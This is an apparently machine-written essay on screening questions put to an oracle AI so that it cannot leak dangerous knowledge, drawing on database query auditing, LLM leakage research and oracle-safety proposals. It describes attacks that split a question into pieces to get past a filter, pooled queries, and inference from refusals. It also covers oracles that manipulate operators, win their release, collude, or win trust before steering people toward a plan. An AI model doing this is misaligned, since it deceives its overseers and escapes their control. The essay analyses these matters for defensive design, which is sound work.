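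They define forbidden knowledge with two lists. One contains the forbidden questions, and the other contains the impermissible answers to each of them. Before the attacker asks anything, he gives each possible answer some probability. Impermissible information leakage measures how far the model's replies move him toward an impermissible answer:

leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

Suppose a company with ten factories is about to close the one in Hull and wants to keep this secret. An outsider thinks each factory is equally likely to close. If replies from the company's chatbot make him 90 per cent sure it is Hull, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1), or 1.98 with natural logarithms.

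| Probability of "Hull" before | Probability after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |

In each of the first two rows, the probability becomes nine times as large, so the logarithm is the same. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by the final probability because an attacker who is 0.9 per cent sure still knows almost nothing. In the third row, the attacker is already nearly sure and has little left to learn.

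If several answers are impermissible, their leakages are added. Answers that aren't on the list don't count, so the company wouldn't have to worry if the outsider became certain that the Leeds factory was closing.

### A limit over many questions

The operator can't know in advance what the model will reply, so the paper uses expected leakage, an average over the possible replies. A filter meets the (k, ε) limit if the expected leakage is at most ε for every set of k questions and every attacker whose starting beliefs are on a list the operator has drawn up. This ε limits leakage, so its values aren't comparable with those of ε in differential privacy.

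Checking every set of k questions would take far too long, so Glukhov and colleagues look for a limit on total leakage that follows from a limit on each reply. They state that if each reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term that measures how much the replies depend on each other once the secret is known.

The extra term is large for the two salary totals in the engineering department, because anyone who knows the woman's pay can calculate either total from the other.

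The total leakage can exceed kε even when the secret determines every reply, which is the case where the paper says the extra term disappears. Suppose five of the ten factories are in the north, five are on the coast, and only Hull is both. The outsider asks whether the closing factory is in the north, and then whether it is on the coast. Either "yes" alone would raise the probability of Hull from 10 to 20 per cent, a leakage of 0.14. Together they make him certain, a leakage of 2.30, which is far more than twice 0.14. The proof in the 2024 version sums over every possible answer to the forbidden question, but the leakage measure counts only the impermissible ones. The limit holds if the measure counts all ten factories and averages over which of them might be closing.

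An operator therefore can't treat kε as a privacy budget. Unlike the guarantee of differential privacy, the limit in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* depends on the attacker's starting beliefs, which change with every reply he gets. If the operator added to the list the beliefs of somebody who already has the earlier replies, the filter would have to treat an ordinary departmental total as highly dangerous, because an attacker who knows the men's total needs only that one answer to find the woman's pay.

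### Random refusals

As an example of a filter that limits leakage, Glukhov and colleagues propose randomized response, which they adapt from a method of asking people sensitive questions in surveys. The filter passes on the model's reply with probability t, and otherwise returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty message. Refusing at random reduces the expected leakage in proportion, so the operator sets

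t = ε / (the expected leakage from the worst possible question)

or 1 if this is more than 1.

In the factory example, the worst question is "Which factory will close?", and answering it leaks log 10, or 2.30. To keep the leakage from each question below 0.23, the filter has to refuse 90 per cent of the time.

The formula uses the same t for every question, so these refusals don't depend on the answer and, as with a simulatable auditor, the asker can't learn anything from them. Calculating a separate t for each question would avoid needlessly refusing 90 per cent of requests for soup recipes, but it is safe only if the operator considers every reply the model could give. If the filter used only the reply the model was about to give, a refusal to say whether Hull is closing would mean "yes", as with the question about the bank.

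If the model's training makes it decline some questions because of what the true answer is, those refusals leak information even if the filter's refusals don't.

Repetition is also a weakness. If the filter makes a new random choice each time, someone who asks the same question 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of getting a reply. To keep the total leakage from 100 questions below 0.23, the operator has to limit each one to 0.0023, which means answering one question in a thousand. In this example the limit holds even for questions whose answers combine, because the asker has less than a 10 per cent chance of getting any reply, but an honest user would almost never get one either.

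### What honest users lose

If refusals are useless to honest users, randomized response reduces the model's expected usefulness to the fraction t of what it was. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every filter that keeps the leakage from each reply below ε. What an honest user can learn about her own question from one reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

- ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about her question if she knew the answer to a forbidden question
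- what the reply reveals about the permissible answers to that forbidden question

The limit applies to every forbidden question on the list, so the one that gives the smallest sum matters most.

Suppose an estate agent in Hull asks whether the factory will still be open next year. Knowing which factory is closing would settle her question, so the second amount is zero. She can learn at most ε, plus whatever the reply reveals about closures elsewhere. Knowing about the factory wouldn't help somebody who wants a soup recipe, so the second amount is large and the limit doesn't restrict him. The limit therefore makes the model less useful mainly to people whose questions overlap with the forbidden ones, such as a chemist who works on the safe storage of a dangerous substance.

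Both the limits and the trade-off depend on what the operator knows. The operator needs the list of forbidden questions and their impermissible answers, and the range of beliefs that attackers might start with, and must also find the worst of all possible questions. Kenthapadi and colleagues made a similar assumption about beliefs for their probabilistic auditor, but they had a fixed table of numbers. An operator can write everything down for a chatbot with one secret about ten factories, but a general-purpose model's forbidden knowledge would include things that nobody has thought to list, and the paper doesn't explain how to find them.

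### Models that hold secrets

Developers also give models information to keep secret, such as confidential instructions or customer records. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested whether models could guard a confidential fact with a password. They used 500 invented scenarios, each with one request that included the password and one that didn't. These are the results for ordinary requests:

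| Model | Kept the secret when the user had no password | Revealed the fact when the password was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 99.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 63.4% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o never leaked the secret in this test, but it failed about one in six authorized users. When the smallest Qwen model failed, it usually gave away the password itself. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Sam and colleagues found that this reasoning often contained the secret. Showing the reasoning to users can therefore leak a secret that the final answer hides. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

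A refusal can even contain the secret. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, gave models trade documents with protected details, such as the name of the exporter, and told the models not to disclose them. Users then tried to get the details. In 52 of the 895 trials that counted, the model's final answer contained a protected value, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted the value. A filter that checked only whether the model had refused would have missed more than half of the leaks. Three of the nine model set-ups never leaked anything, and most of the leaks came from a few of the others.

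Their remedy is to have an ordinary program remove the protected details before the model sees the document. In a related experiment with the same nine set-ups, the details reached the model in all 439 trials without this program and in none of 439 with it. The models still completed 219 of 220 ordinary requests. But the program only removes named fields. When the researchers put protected values in places such as free text, all seven leaks they could check for got through. Lee and Lee also say their design doesn't stop an AI system from reaching a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted, and they think this is probably the most important gap.

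Removing the sensitive field suits secrets that are in a particular record. It doesn't help with dangerous knowledge that an oracle AI learned in training, because that knowledge has no field to remove.

Models can also reveal a secret in text that is supposed to be unrelated to it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked them to write a short story. Another copy of the model then read two stories and guessed which one had been written with a given secret word. None of the stories contained the word, but for five of the seven models the guesses were right between 64 and 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When the secret was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

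Telling the models to avoid anything connected with the word didn't solve this. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of correct guesses fell from 78 to 25 per cent, so a reader who reversed every guess would have been right 75 per cent of the time. The model had written about things so far from the secret that the distance was a clue. When told to hide its word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read the other stories could have guessed the word from the missing lighthouse.

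Short jokes didn't leak the secret word. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a reply that is the same whatever the secret is can't reveal it. A simulatable auditor's refusals are uninformative for a similar reason. In both cases, the protection reduces the variety of what the user gets.

Holtzman and West acknowledge that their experiment has limits. The secrets were single words, the readers were other models, and real work is usually more constrained than writing a story. When they tested five models on five-paragraph essays, four leaked little or nothing. But leakage grew with model size in both families where they compared sizes. The smallest Llama models showed no leakage, while readers guessed the secret word of the 70-billion-parameter model correctly 84 per cent of the time.

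### Monitoring by developers

Developers say they look for patterns across many conversations, besides filtering single ones. In February 2025, Anthropic described a system in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, so that reviewers can spot harm visible only in aggregate. Its example was a click farm, where each click looks harmless. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it blocks replies about biology that its monitors flag as unsafe, sends some cases to human reviewers and may suspend accounts. Its reports on malicious use also describe groups of accounts that it banned after linking them to a single operation.

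These measures are closer to McLeish's 1983 proposal to watch for suspicious patterns of queries than to the matrix test, because they look for suspicious behavior and don't calculate what the answers a user has received imply together. Linking accounts partly addresses collusion, but only if the accounts share something the developer can see.

Monitoring has more time to work if each reply leaks little. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves that an attacker needs at least log(1/e)/I questions, where e is the error rate the attacker accepts and I is the information each reply gives about the secret. If each reply leaks a tenth of a bit and the attacker accepts a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the attack takes at least 67 questions. Halving the leakage per reply doubles this minimum. A limit on questions per account can therefore help, though an attacker can divide the questions among several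 accounts.

Logs also have gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some business customers contracts under which they don't store conversations, which protects the customers' secrets but leaves the companies with less history to compare later questions with. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can't monitor it once users run it on their own computers. Even a developer with a complete log sees only what its own users ask. Someone who asks one company's model about the first stage of a procedure and another company's model about the second is in the same position as the database user whose accomplice has a separate log.

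## How does an oracle differ from a statistical database?

The operators of a statistical database know what they are hiding. Dobkin and colleagues put the secrets in a set called UNKNOWN and the user's knowledge in a set called KNOWN. Each answer adds to KNOWN, and a compromise occurs when the two sets share an item. An auditor can check for this because somebody listed the contents of UNKNOWN before the first query. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose oracle AI, so its questions are harder to screen. Some other differences make screening easier, but another creates a danger that query auditing doesn't look for, because an oracle might choose its answers to influence people. The database papers don't discuss oracles, so applying them here is again an inference.

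### Items that are sensitive only together

Armies and intelligence agencies have a similar difficulty with their own files. They grade facts by secrecy and let each reader see only the grades he has clearance for. Sometimes a collection of facts deserves a higher grade than any single fact in it, which security specialists call the aggregation problem. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a report for the US National Computer Security Center, give the example of an intelligence agency's phone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified. Similarly, someone who knows about one or two broken circuits in a network can't do much with that information, but someone who knows about all of them may notice that the network temporarily depends on a single link.

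Some cases are easy to fix. If a company's name and an agency's name are both public but the contract between them is secret, designers can store the link in a separate table with a higher grade. Ashby and colleagues found no general solution for collections of many items of the same kind, like the phone book. One method is to limit each user to part of the collection. If 1,000 items are harmless in groups of up to 300, the operators can divide them into ten blocks of 100 and let each user see three. But a user may need an item from a fourth block, and two users with different blocks could pool 600 items.

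The phone book also shows why a rule needs a stated purpose. The agency might be hiding its total staff, the size of each department, or the names of people with unusual skills. A limit on the number of entries might protect the staff total, but a single entry could reveal the name of someone with unusual skills. Ashby and colleagues say that operators must understand what they are protecting before they write such a rule. Even then, they may overlook another route to the same secret. If an army classifies the list of its combat units to hide its fighting strength, an adversary might estimate that strength from a list of its communications units.

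*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US secrecy rules, repeats a puzzle about a country with 500 missile silos. The location of any one silo is unclassified and the full set of locations is classified, so the puzzle is whether a list of 23 locations, or 499, should be classified. According to the chapter, no such rule can work, because an adversary can collect the unclassified locations one by one. Under the "keystone principle", if the whole is secret, at least one of its parts must be secret too. Officials should also judge each item as if its reader were an expert who already knew everything unclassified about the subject.

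That assumption serves the same purpose as a shared log. It covers people who collude, have side knowledge or collect answers over time, because the official assumes the worst about all of them. In the engineering department example, once the total for all professors is public, the total for men would have to be kept secret from everyone.

US policy doesn't follow the keystone principle strictly. The executive order quoted by the Federation of American Scientists lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that they don't reveal separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013) repeats the rule under a later order. A court case shows the practical problem with classifying a compilation but not its items. A reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units, at a time when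 an Army regulation called the rating of a single unit unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them, noting that different people could request the ratings one at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1982 and accepted that the collection could be classified. By then, however, the Army had changed its regulation to make each rating confidential, as the keystone principle recommends.

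An oracle's operators could try the same thing by finding the one indispensable step in each dangerous procedure and refusing every question about it, without tracking who had asked what. But they can choose that step only if they know the procedure. Ashby and colleagues report that many database researchers simplify the problem with a "closed-world assumption", under which users reason only from what is in the database. They add that real adversaries also use common sense and outside expert knowledge. For an oracle that can discuss almost anything, the assumption leaves out most of the relevant knowledge.

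### Answers that nobody has yet

The Army had its list of units before anyone asked for it. But an oracle would be most useful for finding things nobody knows, and its operators can't list those in advance.

Suppose a chemist asks which of 10,000 untested compounds would be the best weedkiller. Nobody can tell from the question whether that compound will also be very poisonous to people. A simulatable auditor, which refuses if any possible answer is dangerous, would have to check 10,000 answers, each needing a laboratory study. When a question calls for an essay, almost any text is a possible answer, including harmful ones, so the auditor would refuse every such question, as it does with yes-or-no data.

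The probabilistic auditor avoids this by testing a random sample of possible answers, but when nobody knows the answer to a question, the oracle itself may be the only source of realistic samples. The leakage limit for language models has a similar gap because it requires a list of impermissible answers.

A reviewer could read each answer before releasing it. This review catches dangers nobody foresaw, but the reviewer then knows the dangerous answer, and a refusal at that stage can reveal that there was something to hide.

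### What noise would do to an answer

Differential privacy protects one person's record, and dangerous knowledge has no comparable unit. For an oracle trained on text, the nearest equivalent might be a single document, and training could guarantee that leaving out any one document would hardly change the odds of any answer. But that guarantee would do almost nothing to hide a fact that appears in 1,000 documents, or a conclusion the oracle reached by reasoning from basic chemistry. Differential privacy also wouldn't hide a procedure that works for anyone who follows it, because that is a general fact, like the link between smoking and cancer.

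Noise also has a different effect on technical answers. A clinic's count that is off by ten is still useful to a statistician and doesn't hurt anybody. But suppose a pharmacist asks an oracle for the highest safe dose of a medicine for a child. If the true figure is 40 milligrams and the oracle adds Laplace noise of scale 20, about one answer in nine will be above 70 milligrams.

The noise might not stop a dangerous asker either. Suppose a forbidden process works only within a degree of a particular temperature, and the oracle's answer is off by up to ten degrees. Someone with a laboratory could try temperatures two degrees apart across that range and find one that works in at most 11 attempts. Noise therefore protects best against people who can't test the answer, and they include most honest askers. It also has no obvious meaning when the answer is an explanation, because there is no number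 to change.

False answers have been tried in classified databases. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper in the US National Security Agency's journal, describes replacing secrets with plausible substitutes. A substitute may be a lie, such as recording that a plane full of weapons is carrying food, or a vaguer version of the truth, such as "equipment" for "electronic equipment".

The paper describes two ways a cover story can fail. First, the truth may be available elsewhere. In one example, the database says that a flight is carrying medical supplies, but unclassified tables connect the flight to its pilot, the pilot to an organization, and the organization to reconnaissance missions. Second, the true details that make a cover story believable may expose it. In another example, an organization's specialty in Russian is confidential, so its public entry says only "language" but gives its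 real phone number. A user can look up that number in the phone book, find the employees who share it, and see that they specialize in Russian.

The remedy is another cover story for the phone number. An oracle that gave one false answer would likewise have to answer falsely every question that could expose it, including questions from people with no interest in the secret. A vague but true answer at least wouldn't mislead them. The oracle could tell the chemist that a compound is too dangerous to handle and withhold the reason.

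### Few askers and optional questions

In other respects an oracle's operator has an easier job than a census office, which publishes for everyone, including attackers. An oracle could have a dozen askers, all of whom the operator has investigated. If there is only one copy of the oracle, a single log can record every answer it has given. The operator could check a dozen people for collusion by looking at 66 pairs, while 10,000 users would form about 50 million pairs.

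The simplest solution that Ashby and colleagues describe is to admit only users with clearance for the most sensitive combination in the database. This removes the aggregation problem, because every user is allowed to know the whole. But people who need only harmless facts can't get them, or have to wait for somebody to review and release each one. This may be acceptable for an oracle that works on a few research problems, but not for one that answers the public. It also relies on the clearance investigation, and Ashby and colleagues consider authorized insiders the main threat. A log might not catch such a person, since they warn that a determined adversary can avoid detection by gathering data slowly.

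An oracle's operator can also refuse questions far more often than a statistics office can. An auditor that answers only eight queries is useless to a statistics office, but eight good answers about the causes of a disease might justify building an oracle. Census users also expect exact and consistent totals, while someone looking for a promising drug to test may be satisfied with a rough ranking.

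The operator can also choose not to ask the oracle a question, which prevents the answer from leaking knowledge that nobody has yet. Salaries are in the payroll file whether or not anyone queries it, so somebody could still steal them.

The value of leaving risky questions unasked depends on what AIs other people build. In the LessWrong thread *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one commenter asked why the safety of oracles matters so much when somebody else would eventually build a dangerous AI of another kind. If an oracle is meant to prevent that, its operators need to ask it how to stop other AIs or how to build a safe one. Those questions have large consequences and are hard to screen, but the oracle can't serve its purpose unless someone asks them.

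### An oracle that slants its answers

A statistical database adds up five salaries and gets the same total whoever is asking, and it has no goals that depend on what the reader does next. An oracle chooses among many possible answers, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in 2012 that it might choose its answers to manipulate people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) built a simple model of this worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle picks one output from a list. At least one output would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release gives it the highest possible reward, so in this model any intelligent oracle picks such an output. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle's abilities and goals, reasoning that a design that is safe in that case will be safe in milder ones. The model therefore doesn't show how likely such behavior is.

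Query auditing is meant to stop people from learning too much from true answers, but an oracle's answer can also be dangerous because of what people do in response to it. Suppose the operators ask how they could get answers faster, and the oracle recommends connecting it to more computers. The advice may be true, and it doesn't reveal a secret. An auditor that models only the asker's deductions would compare the advice with the log, find no compromise, and release it.

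The oracle doesn't need a hostile goal for this to happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. An experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how. They invented 26 companies whose profits depend partly on forecasts. If the oracle publishes a forecast, the company earns 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Here are the results for a company that would have earned 6:

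| Published forecast | Profit | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, and it would have raised the company's profit by 75 per cent. By the same mechanism, a forecast of a bank failure could cause one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a "counterfactual oracle". Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, it switches the oracle off without a reward before showing people the answer. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best forecast for the company is therefore 6. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way,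 its error on the hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because they predicted what would happen if nobody read them.

The method works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check later. If the operators ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

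Their other design is a "low-bandwidth oracle", which picks its answer from a short list of messages that the operators consider safe. Combined answers are a problem here too. Suppose the operators are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 32 messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Although the operators have approved only 32 messages, the two oracles can together send any of 1,024. The oracles, rather than the askers, could then collude by each supplying half of a dangerous message.

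A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about later rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore reward it for one answer at a time. With two oracles, the operators have to check the first half of the answer and settle the reward before they ask for the second half. That rules out questions whose halves can't be checked separately.

### Arguments about safe questions

The thread on safe questions began when the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford asked LessWrong's users for suggestions. One was to ask only for answers that people can check, even if they couldn't have found them. Another commenter wanted proofs that a machine could verify. Checking answers protects against false ones, but a correct recipe for a poison would pass. Someone else suggested mixing in questions with known answers, arguing that the oracle would never know which were tests. But a very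 capable oracle might be able to guess what its operators already know.

The longest exchange was about limiting resources, so that the oracle couldn't take over the world's computers to answer a hard question. One commenter proposed adding "consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy" to every question. Others replied that the oracle could use 100 kWh to create a new entity that did the work for it, and that every action eventually affects far more energy than that. The proposer thought the word "total" covered this, but nobody produced a definition the others accepted.

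The strongest reply in the thread was that the same question could be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on the oracle's design and goals, what it knows, how its operators confine it, and what they do with the answers. The database results support this, because the men's total is harmless until someone also has the total for everyone.

Forum users have also argued about oracles that say only "yes" or "no". Any program is a string of bits, so a malicious user could extract one that would help him take over the world by asking whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. Skeptics answer that nobody would ask such questions innocently and that a screener could easily stop them. They are right about this version of the attack, since even a 1,000-byte program would take 8,000 conspicuous questions.

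In a more worrying version, the oracle has the plan. It answers honestly until people trust it, then chooses answers that gradually carry out the plan. One suggested defense is to fix all the questions in advance, show the oracle no reaction, and reset it after each answer, so that it can't steer later questions. If a yes-or-no question has one correct, checkable answer, the oracle also can't plant a message in its answer without getting caught in an error. The risk is greater for questions such as whether to fund a project, where either answer could be defended afterward.

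In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions to ask his two safer designs. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle asked it what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. One entrant proposed that people promise to spend a week observing the world if the system hid the oracle's answer, and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would try to predict that message.

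The same entrant then found a flaw. A hostile AI might appear during that week and write the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict that message and show it to people in the world where the answer wasn't hidden. If many oracles' forecasts overlapped, such messages could pass back from one to the next over decades. He concluded that no oracle capable of long answers should be used. Another commenter called this "too categorical", since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. Someone also pointed out that the hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain power in another.

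Under a partial fix from the discussion, everyone stops using oracles for N days whenever the system hides an answer that looks N days ahead. This pause breaks the chain. The entrant called it a big improvement, but it doesn't help if the hostile AI appears within the N days of a single forecast.

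## What would a question screen that respects these results look like?

Suppose an oracle AI has worked out that one of 1,024 candidate battery designs would also work as a bomb and that the rest are harmless. Its operators want to answer questions about the designs without letting anyone find the dangerous one, so they require that, whatever answers an asker has received, at least 64 designs could still be the dangerous one. Someone who starts with no suspicions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it, and the limit keeps that chance at 1 in 64 or below as they receive answers.

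The database papers don't discuss screening questions to an oracle AI, so the design conclusions here are inferences from their results. The case is easier than any real one because the operators can list every possible secret before the first question.

### Ten harmless questions

An asker numbers the designs from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. He then asks whether the first digit of the dangerous design's number is 1, whether the second is, and so on. A screen that judges each question on its own passes all ten, because either answer to any one of them would leave 512 candidates, but the ten answers together identify the design.

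A cumulative screen keeps a log and counts the candidates that fit all the answers so far. It allows four of these questions, which cut the candidates to 512, 256, 128 and 64, and refuses the fifth. But if each asker has a separate log, two accomplices can each ask about four different digits. Together they learn eight of the ten digits, leaving 4 candidates, and a third accomplice could get the last two digits. A single log for everybody prevents this, but then all the oracle's users together can learn only four digits.

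Dangerous knowledge is rarely as easy to divide as a list of numbered designs, but Glukhov and colleagues showed that a program can divide it. In their experiments, a small language model broke a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, put them to a larger model and combined the replies, while a filter checked every question and reply. The forbidden questions were multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and the filter flagged all of them as unsafe when given them whole. The researchers also had the small model try to trick the larger one into answering directly.

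| Attack (by Mistral-7B) | Average leakage | Flags per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Tricking the larger model | 0.43 | 1.15 |

An attacker whose confidence in the right answer rose from 25 to 81 per cent would score 0.95, while a rise from 25 to 55 per cent would score 0.43. An attack typically took six exchanges, so the filter missed nearly all the pieces. With this model, the gap between the two attacks on chemistry questions was small enough to be due to chance.

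### A refusal that gives the answer away

A cumulative screen can still fail if its decision to refuse depends on the answer. Suppose 128 candidates are left and somebody asks, "Is it among these 63?" A "no" would leave 65, so the screen allows it. A "yes" would leave 63, which is below the screen's limit, so the screen refuses. An asker who knows the limit can infer from the refusal that the answer is "yes", which leaves him with 63 candidates.

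He can do much better if he uses refusals from the beginning:

1. He divides the designs into blocks of 63 and asks about one block at a time. The screen answers "no" until he reaches the block with the dangerous design, and then it refuses.
2. He asks about half of that block. A "no" rules out that half, and a refusal rules out the other.
3. He keeps halving what remains until he has a single design.

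After 15 full blocks, only 79 candidates are left, so his next block can have only 15 designs. If the dangerous design is one of the last 64, he never gets a refusal that helps him. Otherwise, with a 15 in 16 chance, he identifies it with at most 21 questions. The screen has followed its rule, since the answers in its log always leave at least 64 candidates.

### Refusing whatever the answer is

The operators can stop this by having the screen refuse whenever at least one possible answer would leave fewer than 64 candidates. With 128 left, it refuses the question about 63 designs even if the answer is "no". The asker learns nothing from the refusal, as with a simulatable auditor.

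*ANOSY* (2022) applies the same kind of rule to programs that release facts about secret data. The operator chooses a minimum size for the set of secrets that still fit what an attacker has learned. Before replying, the program checks that both "true" and "false" would leave a set at least that large. The exact set may be hard to calculate, so the method tracks a smaller set inside it. If the smaller set is large enough, so is the exact one.

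The screen also refuses questions from honest people. Suppose a manufacturer who is about to build design 17 asks, "Is it design 17?" The answer is a harmless "no" in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, but the screen always refuses, because a "yes" would leave only one candidate.

She can get most of what she wants by asking about 64 designs at once, including hers. Either answer keeps to the limit, and a "no", which has a 15 in 16 chance, clears all 64. But if another manufacturer then asks about a group that shares 32 designs with hers, the screen has to refuse, since a "yes" would leave only the other 32 under suspicion. The operators can avoid these conflicts by dividing the designs into 16 fixed blocks of 64 and revealing which block contains the dangerous one. That clears 960 designs but leaves the 63 harmless designs in the remaining block under suspicion.

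Alternatively, the operators could accept a small risk, as the probabilistic auditor of Kenthapadi and colleagues does. If they allow ten questions about single designs, the chance that any of the answers is "yes" is just under 1 per cent. The screen must then release the answer even if it is "yes", as the auditor would.

Counting candidates also isn't enough if the asker thinks some are more likely than others. Suppose a rumor has convinced him that design 17 is ten times as likely as any other. After four halvings that don't rule it out, he still has 64 candidates, but he is 14 per cent sure that it is design 17. Without the rumor, he would be 1.6 per cent sure.

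Angerona, the auditor that Guarnieri and colleagues built, can handle this because it limits the asker's confidence directly. The operators could set it to keep everyone's confidence in any one design below 1 in 63. Before answering a yes-or-no query, it computes how confident the asker would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and refuses if either would reach the threshold. It would refuse the first halving for the asker who has heard the rumor, because one of the two answers would make him 1.9 per cent sure of design 17. Guarnieri and colleagues prove that it allows every query that is safe in this sense.

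Angerona has two gaps that would matter for an oracle. It estimates a user's beliefs from only that user's own queries, so accomplices can still pool their answers. It also stops checking a secret once the user's estimated belief in it has passed the threshold, so an asker who arrives already fairly sure of design 17 could use the oracle to confirm it.

### A list of questions fixed in advance

If the operators publish the list of questions in advance, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, they can check the whole list at once. For each of the 1,024 designs, they write down the replies that the list would get if that design were the dangerous one. Designs with the same replies form a group, and no asker can tell its members apart. The list passes if every group has at least 64 members. For a list of 20 questions, a computer can work out all 20,480 replies almost instantly.

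The ten questions about binary digits fail the check because every group has only one member. A joint check covers all askers, including accomplices, because it assumes that one person reads all the replies. It doesn't cover knowledge gained outside the replies. For example, someone who had already tested 40 harmless designs from the dangerous block would be left with 24 candidates.

If the operators remove a question before anyone knows its answer, the removal reveals nothing about that answer. If they also told the oracle to withhold disruptive answers, a refusal would again reveal something about the answer.

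The main drawback is that nobody can ask a follow-up question. A researcher who learns that a battery overheats would like to ask why, but she has to choose that question before she knows about the overheating. The operators could publish a second list next year, but they would have to check it together with the first, because two lists that each leave 64 candidates can leave 4 when combined.

For a real oracle, nobody has a list of possible secrets, so people would have to judge the questions by reading them. Seeing the questions side by side would help with a pair like Yip's two look-ups. But a list of 100 questions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and reviewers can't think about each one.

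### A supermajority vote

Voters who judged each of the ten binary questions on its own would pass them all, however large a majority the rule required, but a single voter who counted the questions in the log would stop at the fifth.

A supermajority is also a poor way to catch a danger that few people notice. Suppose that each of 12 voters has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a question would complete a dangerous combination, and a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless question by mistake. If they vote without talking to each other, the results are as follows:

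| Rule | Dangerous questions approved | Harmless questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 70% | 5% |
| Two-thirds of the 12 must approve | 72% | 0.02% |
| Any of the 12 can veto | 1.4% | 46% |

The two-thirds rule lets through slightly more of the dangerous questions than one person would, because a question fails only if five voters notice the problem. A veto catches nearly all of the dangerous questions but rejects almost half of the harmless ones. Discussion before the vote should help, since a voter who sees the danger can explain it to the others.

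The vote's refusals don't leak the answer as long as the voters decide before the oracle replies. But the voters are a risk because they need to read the log. If two askers had separate logs with four halvings in each, any voter who read both would be down to 4 candidates. The operators therefore have to apply the limit to everything a voter can read, as they would for an asker. Voting on every question also takes time, which would make it hard to use an oracle for work that needs hundreds of small answers.

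### Only "yes" or "no"

The ten binary questions already obey this rule, so short replies alone don't protect the design.

The third permitted reply, "undetermined", makes the attack faster. The asker divides the designs into three groups, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and asks, "If I toss a coin tomorrow, count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and add the dangerous design's group number, will the total be at least 2?" For group 0 the answer is "no", for group 2 it is "yes", and for group 1 it depends on the coin, so the oracle replies "undetermined". Each question now cuts the candidates to about a third, so the asker finds the design in seven questions instead of ten.

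Short replies protect a secret if all askers share one limit on the number of questions, even if the operators don't know what the secret is. Four yes-or-no replies can form only 16 patterns. Any plan the asker follows leads him to name at most one design for each pattern, so at most 16 designs. The chance that the dangerous design is among them is at most 16 in 1,024, or 1 in 64. For any secret, each yes-or-no reply can at most double the asker's chance of naming it.

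Every response that the asker can tell apart counts. If the oracle can answer "undetermined", four questions give 81 possible patterns of responses and a chance of up to 8 per cent. If it can also refuse, there are 256 patterns and the chance could be up to 25 per cent.

This protection limits the asker's chances before he starts, so a lucky guess can still succeed. A single yes-or-no question, such as "Is it design 17?", leaves one candidate if the answer is "yes". The rule also treats all topics alike. An honest engineer looking for the cheapest of the 1,024 batteries needs ten yes-or-no replies, as does somebody looking for the bomb, so a limit of four would stop them both.

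### A limit on the probability of harm

The Scientist AI proposal, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), screens answers by predicting harm instead of using a list of secrets. The system answers a question, and a second copy of it considers several plausible readings of the safety rule and estimates the chance that the answer breaks at least one of them. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user doesn't get the answer. The proposal is meant to stop deliberate misuse, such as the design of biological weapons, as well as accidents, so the battery case is a fair test of it.

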